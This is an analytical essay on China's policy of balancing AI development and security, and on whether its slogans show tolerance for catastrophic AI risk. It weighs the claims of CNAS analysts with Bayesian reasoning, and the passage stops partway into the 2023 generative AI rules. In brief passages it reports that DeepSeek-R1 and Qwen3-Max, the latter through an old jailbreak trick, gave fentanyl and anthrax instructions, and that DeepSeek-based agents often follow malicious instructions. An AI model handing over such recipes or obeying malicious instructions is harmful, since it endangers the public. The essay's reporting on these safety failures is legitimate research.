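# China's development-first AI policy as evidence of its tolerance for AI risk

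## What does the Chinese Communist Party mean by balancing development and security?

The Chinese Communist Party treats economic and technological development as necessary for solving the country's other problems, including security. Analysts abroad call this the development-first doctrine, a label Chinese officials do not use. In artificial intelligence, the doctrine appears in slogans such as "not developing is the greatest insecurity", in the Party's standing formula of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), and in the AI+ initiative. AI+ is a programme to put AI to use across industry, science, consumption, public services and government. It is mainly about diffusion, the spread of existing AI into everyday use, rather than building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

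Some Western writers use the doctrine as evidence for the recklessness claim, which is that China's leaders or developers accept more catastrophic AI risk than their Western counterparts do. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, including harm through loss of human control over it. These writers reason that a government that ranks development so high will tolerate more of that risk.

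Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept a risk one recognises. A government that pushes AI development hard may be accepting a danger it sees, but it may also think the danger is small, or see no way to reduce it, for instance because a rival would build the same systems anyway. Only the first case is risk tolerance. A text in which Chinese leaders praise development is therefore weak evidence of risk tolerance unless it also shows which dangers they had in mind and what they would give up to avoid them.

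### Who makes the policy

In China, the Party sets AI policy and the state carries it out. The Politburo, the leadership body around General Secretary Xi Jinping, sets priorities, which the State Council, China's cabinet, turns into national plans and regulations. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, steers programmes and investment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of AI services for the public. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission, so many AI rules originate in a body that belongs to both the Party and the state.

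The legislature has since written this hierarchy into the Cybersecurity Law, in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 3 now ties cybersecurity work to the Party's leadership and to Xi's security doctrine, the "holistic view of national security", as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, an essay on carrying out the law. The amendments also added the law's first article on AI, which supports basic research and key technologies and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and new methods of supervision.

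At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI, an emphasis on application, and development in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. *理论学习参考* (2026), a study reader from the propaganda department of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, reprints his remarks. The Chinese word translated here as "safe" is *anquan*, which can also mean "secure".

### A fixed formula and an ambiguous word

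"Coordinating development and security" is a *tifa* (提法), a fixed formula that the Party repeats until it decides to change it, so a new word can signal a new policy. Usually a leader uses the phrase, a plenum (a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee) adopts it, drafters copy it into a Five-Year Plan, and Party members then study it. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, an annotated translation of a chapter from a Party manual, ranks plenum documents among the most authoritative in Chinese policy. As an example of the study materials, the Party committee of one school at the Beijing Institute of Technology compiled a reading pack for branch meetings in April 2026, the *2026 年 4 月组织生活学习材料汇编*, and about a hundred of its pages contain the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan.

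Officials drafting AI documents therefore have little choice about including the formula. Its presence is poor evidence of what anyone thinks about AI, though changes in its wording are better evidence.

The slogan "development is the hard truth" belongs to Deng Xiaoping, the leader of China's market reforms, whose talks on a tour of southern China in January and February 1992 praised the growth of the special economic zones. The slogan's usual form is 发展才是硬道理, as in the title of an article in Nanjing Audit University's *南审党外人士学习材料* (2024), a study pack for staff outside the Party. The word 才 makes the claim exclusive, so that only development is the hard truth. In May 2025, the State Council Information Office, the cabinet's publicity arm, used a different version in a white paper (an official policy statement), *新时代的中国国家安全* (*China's National Security in the New Era*, 2025): 发展是硬道理、安全也是硬道理,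 "development is a hard truth, security is a hard truth too". This version had to omit 才, because otherwise the second half of the line would contradict the first.

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (freedom from threats to the state or regime). Translators have to choose one, and their choices differ. *New White Paper* (2025), a post by the China scholar Andrew Erickson, contains the state news agency's English abstract of the white paper and a rough translation of the full text. 人民安全 is "the people's security" in the abstract but "people's safety" in a heading of the rough translation. 安全发展 is "safe development" in the rough translation but "security-based development" in the Sinocism newsletter's machine translation of an article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin (2026). An English reader would think "safe development" was about accidents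 and "security-based development" was about enemies.

Foreign readers of the white paper depend on such choices more than usual. The government issued a short English abstract instead of a full translation, and the white paper was China's first specifically on national security, as the Jamestown Foundation notes in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*.

### How security joined growth

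The Party emphasized economic growth well before it began to pair growth with security. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, the Party before Xi judged local leaders by the economic growth of the places they ran, though the Center notes that scholars disagree about how much growth helped an official's career. Officials worked under slogans such as "development is the solution to all of our problems".

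Security officials and economists both grew dissatisfied. Security officials saw that economic opening had brought in the internet, foreign ideas and corruption, and that corruption had helped the CIA build a network of informants inside the Party. Economists saw that exports and construction could not drive growth forever, and that pollution and inequality would slow it. Xi responded to the security officials on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the new Central National Security Commission, by setting out his holistic view of national security (总体国家安全观). Under this doctrine, officials were to take economic, political and ideological threats as seriously as military ones. He responded to the economists with a "new development concept", in which the kind of growth mattered as much as the amount.

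Xi spoke of coordinating development and security as early as 2014, but the phrase took years to reach economic planning. The decisive step came on 29 October 2020, when the fifth plenum of the 19th Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025). Jie Dalei, in *理论视野下的安全与发展* (*Security and Development in Theoretical Perspective*), points out that officials had used the phrase before, but the plenum gave it a higher rank. The plenum placed it in the guiding ideology for economic and social development and devoted the thirteenth part of the proposals to the subject. (The Center's editors misdate this plenum to 2021.) On 11 December 2020 Xi told a Politburo study session to seek a "dynamic balance" between the two aims. For the 15th plan (2026–2030), the fourth plenum of the 20th Central Committee listed "upholding the coordination of development and security"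 among the principles that economic and social development must follow, as Chen notes at the start of his article.

Compared with a pure growth target, the addition did mark more caution. A manual that the Party sent to its committees across the country in 2022, translated by the Center for Strategic Translation, warned cadres that development and higher living standards "are not everything". Officials who once had only to meet a growth target now also had to worry about pollution, debt and unrest.

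But the dangers in the manual are mostly dependence, discontent and foreign pressure. It is especially concerned with "strangleholds", the points in a supply chain where another country can cut off technology that Chinese firms need, and its remedy is self-sufficiency. In that context, innovation became a "matter of our survival". So in technology, the security half of the formula supports the same policies as the development half. A Party that grew more anxious about security could therefore want AI sooner, and its caution about relying on foreigners may well work against caution about AI.

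Another reason for caution is that the Center's editors admit they cannot tell whether the manual's security arguments were the real reasons for each policy or justifications added afterward, since warning of danger is an easy way to get a reluctant bureaucracy to act.

### Does development come first?

Anyone who opens the 2025 white paper in search of a ranking will find several. Within a few pages the State Council Information Office makes all of these statements:

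- High-quality development is the "first task" (第一要务), and safeguarding national security is the "top-priority matter" (头等大事).
- Development is the foundation, and security is the prerequisite.
- Not developing is the greatest insecurity, and without high-level security there is no high-quality development.

Each line gives first place to both. A quotation that stops at the comma will support whichever thesis the person quoting it prefers.

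Other authoritative wording gives more weight to security. The *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2025), the Party's newspaper, quoted a Politburo meeting of 29 August on the need to hold the "bottom line" of not sacrificing security for development. Taken literally, that is stricter than anything in the growth era, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Party will sacrifice anything for development. However, the statement was general and did not refer to any particular technology.

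To "coordinate" (统筹) development and security implies that someone at the centre draws up one plan for both aims, but it doesn't imply how much weight each gets. The variant 发展和安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security", does give them equal weight, at least in name. China's best-known use of it is in the foreign ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (*Global AI Governance Initiative*) of October 2023, a set of proposals to other governments. The ministry urged all countries to follow the principle of equal emphasis, warned that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee, and asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times. It proposed testing and assessment by level of risk, and supported discussion of an international AI body under the United Nations. It also defended development, opposing exclusive blocs and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI.

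The evidence suggests that "equal emphasis" carries weight at home as well as abroad, and that its meaning is close to that of "coordinate". In the domestic chapter of the white paper, the State Council Information Office invokes equal emphasis as the principle for building a system to supervise and assess AI. Chen, writing for Party readers, presents equal emphasis as part of what Xi means by coordination. Still, the phrase used for AI is the one that makes the parity explicit, and the white paper places new technologies at the "frontier" of the whole balancing problem.

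The white paper comes closest to stating a risk tolerance when it describes China's security as "relative" and expressly rejects the pursuit of absolute security. This remark has more to do with alliances and armaments than with accidents, because elsewhere the paper uses "absolute security" mainly to criticize powerful states that seek safety at the expense of others. Read in isolation, the remark admits only that some risk must remain, which any government could admit. The paper also repeats an older and more telling maxim that the speed of development must fit what society can bear, which is a kind of tolerance limit, though the paper attaches no number to it.

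Party doctrine ranks risks by size. The white paper prioritizes preventing risks to the whole country that could "delay or interrupt" national rejuvenation, the Party's goal of restoring China to greatness, and it treats avoiding systemic risk as a bottom line. An AI catastrophe would clearly qualify if the leadership believed one was possible. But if slow progress could also "delay" rejuvenation, then falling behind in AI qualifies as well as losing control of it, and an official can cite the doctrine for speeding up or for slowing down.

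### Whose security?

China defines national security broadly, as Yohei Goto of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies observes in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (2025). A section heading in China's white paper calls for putting political security first. The drafters define the core of political security as the security of the regime and the system, above all the Party's leadership and hold on power. They call "people's security" the ultimate purpose. They see no conflict between the two priorities because they hold that Party, people and state form a single community.

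Officials are also expected to consider every other risk with political security in mind, and to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. Xi has applied this to technology for years. In October 2024 he repeated that a Party that cannot pass the test of the internet cannot pass the test of long-term rule, a line reprinted in the Huazhong reader.

A leadership that puts its own survival first has a strong motive to fear an AI system that nobody controls, since the Party would not control it either. But the same priority also draws regulators towards chatbots that say the wrong thing about politics, a nearer and more familiar danger than a catastrophe. A rule made in the name of *anquan* may therefore be strict and still have nothing to do with mass harm. Only what the rule forbids can show whether it addresses that risk.

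### The argument inside China

Some Chinese writers treat the balance as an unsolved problem. Jie, an associate professor of international studies at Peking University, writes that development and security can support each other, since wealth pays for defence and war deters investment. But he notes that if this were the only way they related, there would be nothing to coordinate.

Development and security may also compete. Resources are limited, and each extra unit spent on either aim brings less benefit than the one before. Jie's examples are the Soviet Union, which put too much into heavy and military industry, and spare capacity in supply chains, which makes a country harder to hurt but less efficient. In a simple model, which is not Jie's, a planner divides a budget between development *D* and security *S* and values the outcome as u(D) + w·v(S), where u and v are the benefits and *w*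 is the weight on security. The best split is where the last yuan brings the same gain on either side, u′(D) = w·v′(S). That split depends on *w*, which the Party's formula does not specify. "Equal emphasis" does not supply it, because development and security have no common unit. An outsider asking about risk tolerance wants to know something close to *w*.

Finally, the two aims may come into conflict as a country grows stronger. Other countries become afraid and try to contain it, so its pursuit of security ends up harming its development. Its own idea of security also expands. Jie traces American aims from staying out of Europe's conflicts in 1821, to shaping a friendly environment in the 1940s, to ending tyranny in the world in 2005. He notes that Chinese foreign-policy language has likewise moved from using a period of opportunity to "shaping" national security. This argument applies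 to any race, including one for AI, but it doesn't cover a technology that is dangerous no matter who holds it, which is the concern with catastrophic AI risk.

Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the main state research academy, thinks China gives security too much weight relative to development. He made this argument in a speech in late 2024, shortly after taking part in a symposium on the economy with Premier Li Qiang. *Pearls and Irritations* published the speech as *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. Zhang warned of a trap of "pan-securitization". He suggested that whenever China concentrates on growth, Washington may stir up tension so that Beijing turns to security instead, much as the American "Star Wars" missile-defence programme had drawn in the Soviet Union. He said China "must not sacrifice development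 for security" and that, for a large developing country, development is the greatest security.

That last remark supports the recklessness claim only if it is taken out of context. Zhang Ming wanted less security in the sense of less geopolitical defensiveness. His remedies were flexible diplomacy, more stimulus, opening the service sector to small private firms and a unified national market. He did not propose relaxing any safety standard, and his speech mentions AI only in reference to research that combines it with economics. His position was also close to the official line, since the 2025 white paper also rejects the inflation of security.

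Chen, by contrast, emphasizes security. He is the minister of state security and heads the main civilian intelligence service. In an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, he writes that neither security nor development can last without the other, but nearly all of what follows concerns security. He calls for struggles against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockade, beginning with subversion because he puts political security first.

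The minister discusses AI under the struggle against blockade. In the full Chinese text, which the Huazhong reader reprints, he wants China to press ahead with AI research, industry and applications, and to master the technologies that it cannot buy or beg from others. In a clause of the same sentence, he also calls for assessing and guarding against the potential risks of frontier technology, but he doesn't say what those risks are. He describes technological competition between the great powers as close-quarters combat, cites the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, and wants his own service to use AI. China's top security official thus presents faster progress in AI largely as a security measure, which fits poorly with any reading in which "development" means speeding AI up and "security" means slowing it down.

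The Party's formula is compatible with both Zhang Ming's rule against sacrificing development for security and the Politburo's bottom line, which forbids the reverse. This flexibility is probably a large part of the formula's appeal.

### Grain, carbon and bank loans

Officials apply the same formula outside computing. CCAS, an Indian research group on China, summarised a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* that used it to explain energy and food policy. The commentator wrote that some localities, eager to meet carbon targets, had "stepped on the sudden brake", and wanted them to secure the energy supply first. Others had let farmland be used for purposes other than growing grain, or had faked records when replacing fields they had built over. In finance, the State Council Information Office uses the formula's language to discuss property developers, local government debt and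 troubled small banks.

Balancing development and security has different practical effects in different fields, and these do not reflect a single attitude to risk. For farmland, security limits local development because officials may not build on land needed to feed the country. For carbon targets, it limits environmental policy to protect production. In finance it limits lending, while in chips and AI it often means more investment.

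The white paper lists AI as one of twenty fields of national security, between biology and data. The formula of balancing development and security does not prove that China accepts catastrophe from AI, because by the same reasoning it would prove that China accepts famine and a banking collapse, which nobody believes. The formula's meaning in each field depends on the measures that accompany it. Food security has a red line of 1.8 billion mu of arable land, about 120 million hectares. Workplace safety has a count of accidents (21,800 in 2024, including nine in the gravest categories) and a procedure for determining who was to blame. For AI, the white paper sets no figure or red line of its own, but calls for building a system of supervision and assessment and speeding up legislation.

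## Why do some Western analysts read this doctrine as recklessness, and what would prove them right?

China's national security white paper sets no red line for AI, so outsiders have to judge the leadership's tolerance for AI risk from other evidence. Some judge it to be very high. The best-known statement of the recklessness claim is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who both then worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wrote that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China", referring to accidents on the scale of a new pathogen or a hacked electrical grid.

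Drexel and Kelley's article bases its case on China's history and institutions. It never mentions "not developing is the greatest insecurity" or the formula of coordinating development and security. Inferring recklessness from those slogans requires a further argument, which is weaker than the one Drexel and Kelley make.

### Drexel and Kelley's case

Drexel and Kelley begin with how China handles accidents. They argue that in the United States, a disaster fills the news and alarms the public, and safety rules follow. They cite a train derailment in Ohio in February 2023, after which state legislators took up new safety regulations. In China, the state censors the news and routinely falsifies death tolls, so people cannot demand change after accidents they never heard about. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia". They say even the scandals that became public, such as the poisoned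 infant formula of 2008 and the high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, led to scapegoating and reform plans but did little for public safety.

These analysts also argue that officials suppress bad news because reporting it puts their careers at risk, which lets problems grow. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation drive, officials covered up the early signs of a famine in which an estimated 30 million people starved. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports of contaminated blood while at least a million people contracted HIV. The government hid the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat. Even so, it took weeks to acknowledge that COVID-19 spread between people, and by then seven million people had left Wuhan.

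Another reason is China's urge to catch up. Drexel and Kelley argue that a challenger in a great-power contest is usually more willing to take risks than the incumbent, and China wants to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. As a precedent, they cite China's rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, during which a rocket crashed into a Chinese town.

Finally, these analysts cite Chinese attitudes toward AI risk. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The analysts also quote Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, who said Beijing would accept AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

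Analysts who read the doctrine as recklessness acknowledge that China regulates AI, but argue that much of this law exists to keep companies obedient and competitive. They also acknowledge that China trails the United States, but argue that engineers can steal or copy a foreign model, strip out its safety features and find dangerous uses for it without leading the field. They concede that the United States, as the pioneer, also faces a high risk of damaging failures.

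This argument is fairly strong on accidents but much weaker on risk tolerance, because most of it describes ignorance of risk. Officials who hide bad news make a catastrophe more likely, but leaders cannot knowingly accept a danger that nobody has told them about. Disaster amnesia and the optimism in the Ipsos survey are also failures to see risk, and the survey polled the public, not Politburo members. Only the catch-up argument and Lee's remark concern a willingness to accept known risks.

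Whether a government is ignorant or reckless matters for what to do next, because better information could change an ignorant government's behaviour, but a reckless one already has that information. Someone who only fears a Chinese accident may not care about the distinction, since either kind of government can cause the same disaster.

Drexel and Kelley also list Chinese disasters without comparing their frequency with that of disasters elsewhere. Their own examples of what an AI accident might look like include the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets and NotPetya, a cyberattack that Russia launched against Ukraine and that then infected computers worldwide.

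### How the claim has changed since 2023

CNAS researchers have restated the claim several times, often more bluntly. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that in China technological promise outweighs risk "pretty much every time", and she wondered whether Beijing's support for international standards was just for show. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote of an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) says that, despite the government's regulations, China's "deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk.

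In *Red Lines* (2026), also for CNAS, Daniel Remler argues that China's AI governance is an instrument of political control and is "not about safety in the Western sense".

In late 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, reported that he and his colleagues had easily obtained accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max produced similar recipes in response to a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. On AI, he advised readers to expect "China first, not safety first". This is better evidence than the Great Leap Forward because it concerns AI models and a danger that could kill many people. However, it is evidence about companies, and inferring the leadership's intentions from it still requires an argument.

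The policy advice attached to the claim has shifted as well. In 2023 Drexel and Kelley wanted to restrict China's access to research that is easy to weaponise, promote global safety standards and monitor advanced laboratories for signs of danger. By 2025 CNAS was recommending "decisive technical superiority" over China and an American message to the world that dwelt less on risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's article among the arms-race arguments behind a push to adopt AI everywhere. It accuses AI technologists of using the pretence of such a race to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. How the claim is used doesn't affect whether it is true, but it does make an error more dangerous, because the United States could take on extra risk to stay ahead of a rival that is not reckless.

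### From the slogan to catastrophe

The development-first doctrine appears to supply what the history lacks, which is a statement of intent from the leadership. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often invoke the slogan when they discuss AI. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, translates it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". To infer recklessness from it, one has to hold all of the following:

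1. The slogan states a priority.
2. The priority governs decisions.
3. Those decisions extend to catastrophic risk.
4. The resulting tolerance exceeds America's.

The slogan would state a priority in the relevant sense only if it ranked development above safety. Read literally, it treats development as a means to security, and the Party's other statements put both aims first, so evidence of a ranking would have to come from elsewhere.

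For the priority to govern decisions, officials and companies must act on it even when doing so has serious drawbacks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, cautions that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi and that bureaucrats in Beijing do not fully control Chinese companies. Colville, however, notes that provincial governments constantly flouted environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. He worries that they will treat AI safety the same way now that the State Council wants 70% AI penetration of the economy and society within two years. But he also cites the zero-Covid years, when Beijing demanded disease control at the expense of growth and officials ignored basic safety protocols, sometimes with fatal results. He is therefore describing officials who overdo whatever the centre asks for, and they would probably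 enforce a strict AI safety campaign just as crudely.

Those decisions are evidence of a tolerance for catastrophic risk only if leaders who put up with polluted rivers would also knowingly accept mass death or a loss of control over AI. The Party's concern for its own survival counts against this, as Thorbecke points out in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), a Bloomberg column.

Evidence that China's leadership recognises the dangers of AI has grown since 2023. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a framework in which China's most influential AI standards body set out its concerns, including loss of control over AI and abuse of open-source models. Early in 2026 Xi himself raised a possible loss of control over frontier AI, perhaps for the first time, according to the article *Technological trade-offs*. This awareness makes caution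 more likely, but if the leadership presses ahead anyway, that would suggest more tolerance for risk than if it had never considered the danger.

Judging whether China tolerates more AI risk than America requires a measure of American tolerance, and Chinese slogans don't provide one. For that, Drexel and Kelley cited the Ipsos survey and a backlash in Washington and Silicon Valley against the motto "move fast and break things". Both describe the United States in 2022 and 2023.

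Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the argument is more likely than not to fail even though each step looks reasonable. The slogan would then not show that China is reckless, though the claim might still be true for other reasons, including the ones Drexel and Kelley give.

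### Other reasons to talk this way

Chinese leaders may put development first because they think a catastrophe is unlikely or far away, rather than because they have a high tolerance for risk. In *China is scared of AI* (September 2026), Kyle Chan writes that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but believe it is still a long way from taking off because their computing power is limited and their progress is slower. Policymakers seem to agree. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

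Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can "also feel the risks". Xu was wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of danger Americans were debating, and he acknowledged a need for balance, but out of context the remark sounds like an admission of recklessness. Even in context, speeding up to find out is an odd response to a danger that others say they have already encountered.

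Official statements about risk may also be tactical. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), which Tsinghua University's security centre republished, Dong Ting argues that countries now compete over how to define AI risk. Dong thinks the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models casts American companies as essential partners in controlling it. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese officials who publicly dismiss catastrophic risk may therefore be resisting an American agenda, whatever they privately believe, and those who publicly endorse AI safety may be seeking influence over the rules.

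Another explanation for the policy is fear of stagnation. In 2024 Sheehan judged China's leaders to be at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that since 2017 Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders saw China's technological standing and its economy. After DeepSeek's success, confidence in Chinese AI rose while the economy was weak, the first time the two had diverged. This explanation only partly counters the recklessness claim. If leaders recognise a catastrophic risk and accept it because they fear stagnation more, they are still tolerating the risk.

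The most interesting rival explanation is the follower argument. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can piggyback on American work on the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Chorzempa believes they take powerful AI more seriously than most people suppose, though he calls himself an outlier for thinking so. A laboratory could therefore believe that advanced AI is both near and dangerous and still press on, because it expects an American company to meet each danger first.

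Relying on American safety work is sensible only if American companies solve the problems, share the solutions, and stay far enough ahead to do so in time, and if those solutions also work on Chinese models. Colville's tests raise doubts about whether Chinese laboratories borrow this work, because a trick that OpenAI had long since blocked still worked on Qwen3-Max. Perhaps Chinese companies copy capabilities more eagerly than safeguards. The argument also weakens as they catch up, since a company at the frontier has nobody to follow. Chorzempa was also describing laboratories, so attributing the same reasoning to the Politburo is a further guess.

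### How far a slogan should move anyone

All of these explanations predict that Chinese leaders will praise development, and so does the recklessness claim. That is the basic problem with the slogan as evidence. An observation favours a claim only so far as it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a belief:

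odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

In an illustrative calculation, an analyst starts at even odds on whether China tolerates more catastrophic AI risk than the United States does. If China is more tolerant, the probability of hearing the development-first slogan is 0.95. If it is not, the probability is still 0.85, because leaders who feared stagnation or thought the danger remote would use the same words. The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, so hearing the slogan raises the analyst's belief in the claim from 50% to about 53%. An observation with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 3, and would raise that belief from 50% to 75%.

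Quoting ten slogans adds almost nothing to quoting one, because drafters have to copy the Party's fixed formulas. Ten independent slogans would make up the difference, since 1.12 to the tenth power is about 3.

The slogan's disappearance would be more informative. On the same figures, the chance of not hearing it is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false, so its absence would cut belief from 50% to 25%. The stronger test can also lower an analyst's belief, from 50% to about 33%, if they look properly for the observation that has a 0.6 chance of appearing if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and do not find it.

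A defender of the recklessness claim would probably dispute the 0.85 probability that a cautious leadership would use such a slogan. If that probability were only 0.5, hearing the slogan would raise belief in recklessness to about 66%, a meaningful increase. The dispute depends on how often cautious Chinese leaders talk like this, and the evidence suggests they do so very often. Sheehan describes the phrase as long-standing, and officials use similar language about grain and bank debt.

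### What better evidence would look like

Better evidence would come from decisions in which caution would have held back development and the government chose development anyway. Suppose regulators named a catastrophic danger in writing, required developers to guard against it, and later lifted the requirement to help industry. A belief that the danger was remote could not easily explain that, unless new research had changed their minds. The CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI in 2023, but this counts as such evidence only if the duties it dropped guarded against mass harm rather than speech unwelcome to the Party.

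A province might also waive a compulsory test for dangerous capabilities to reach its AI adoption target. Colville's nearest case is Hello Auto, a new self-driving venture that planned to have 70,000 vehicles in China by 2027. One of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in a city in Hunan. The episode suggests haste, but the harm was local, China already had standards for self-driving cars, and Colville does not report that anyone waived them.

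Refusing a cheap restraint may reveal the most about a government's tolerance for AI risk. A government should accept a restraint when its cost *c* is less than Δp × L, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss a catastrophe would cause. Suppose a testing requirement costs 10 million yuan and lowers the probability by one in ten thousand (again, invented figures). A government that understood this and refused would be valuing the loss at less than 100 billion yuan, which is far too low for an event that might kill millions. Refusing an expensive restraint, such as a long pause in development, is much weaker evidence of risk tolerance. Even a government that refuses a cheap restraint may doubt that it would lower the probability, so analysts would also need evidence that the government recognises the danger.

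Some companies publish frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. The post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that requiring such policies would require little sacrifice from the Chinese Communist Party and plainly benefit it, because a global catastrophe would hurt Chinese people and their rulers too. If Beijing accepted that reasoning and still refused, the recklessness claim would be much stronger. Colville's complaint that the state will not restrict open-source models is weaker evidence, because open source has been part of China's development strategy since 2021 and restricting it would set that strategy back.

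The recklessness claim covers developers as well as leaders, so what companies do also counts. Writing about China's AI industry in December 2026, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31. A safety report takes little effort to produce, so the low figure looks bad. But she also describes a change in the preceding weeks, when Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for frontier risks, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model. Moonshot's step is stronger evidence of caution because it made a product less capable, whereas Tencent only had to commission and publish tests.

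### High tolerance and higher tolerance

The 3.6% figure also comes without an American figure for comparison. It bears on whether Chinese developers are careless, but it cannot show that they are more careless than American developers.

People who debate the recklessness claim often confuse whether China tolerates too much AI risk with whether it tolerates more than the United States, and the answers can differ. If Beijing would accept a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this decade in exchange for the benefits, and Washington would accept 10%, China's tolerance would be alarmingly high but only half of America's. If the figures were 0.01% for Beijing and 0.001% for Washington, China would be ten times as tolerant, but neither country would be reckless.

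Remler wants analysts to judge the risk from Chinese AI in absolute terms, because a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own would threaten the United States whether or not an American system was better. This is sensible advice for people who defend computer networks, but it measures what Chinese models can do, not how much risk China tolerates. Remler also uses a relative measure in one of his more striking figures, that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

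The most influential argument in the American debate may not depend on whether China is reckless. Thompson often hears that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. This argument requires only that China refuse to slow down, and a government that thought the danger remote might refuse just as firmly as a reckless one. But its reasons would still affect what happened next. Strong evidence of danger could change the mind of a government that had thought the risk was small. If American laboratories paused, a reckless rival would see a chance to overtake them, while a follower that had been counting on their safety work would lose it.

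## Where does "not developing is the greatest insecurity" come from, and what did it change?

The slogan in Chinese is 不发展是最大的不安全. Its last three characters negate *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety, so the phrase could also mean that not developing is the greatest lack of safety. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) keep Sheehan's translation, "greatest threat to security", which takes *anquan* to mean security.

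In either translation, the slogan means that stagnation is the greatest danger. A person who applied it to AI would be claiming that falling behind is more dangerous than anything AI might do. Someone could believe this without being willing to accept a catastrophe.

### Who has used the phrase

Singer and Sheehan call the phrase common in Party circles but name no leader who coined or used it. The positive version, that development is "the greatest security", is easier to trace. Xi said it of most Asian countries at a May 2014 conference on Asian security in Shanghai, and Zhang Ming said it of large developing countries in the 2024 speech that Pearls and Irritations published. Neither remark was about AI, since Xi was discussing regional peace and Zhang Ming was discussing geopolitics.

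The negative version has reached at least one central document, the national security white paper that the State Council Information Office issued in May 2025, though a white paper ranks below a plenum decision. Singer and Sheehan associate the slogan with AI rules that regulators issued 22 months before the white paper, so the white paper can't have inspired those rules.

The slogan's link to AI regulation comes from the headline of an article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, which the business magazine *Caijing* ran on 14 July 2023, the day after the government published its first rules for generative AI. The headline was 一文读懂生成式AI新规六大亮点——不发展是最大的不安全, or roughly "Six highlights of the new generative AI rules in one article: not developing is the greatest insecurity". Singer and Sheehan, whose Carnegie Endowment paper gives the full title in its notes, cite it because they think it captures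 how far regulators had softened the rules since the first draft.

The headline described a change that regulators had already made when they revised the rules. The rules do not contain the slogan. Article 3 states the principle of "equal emphasis on development and security", the same formula the foreign ministry offered to other governments three months later.

### What changed between April and July 2023

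The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. A CAC meeting approved the final text on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, according to the order that issued it. Seven agencies jointly issued the text on 10 July as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balances regulation and innovation, Kawashima (2025) describes the revision as a sharp turn towards innovation.

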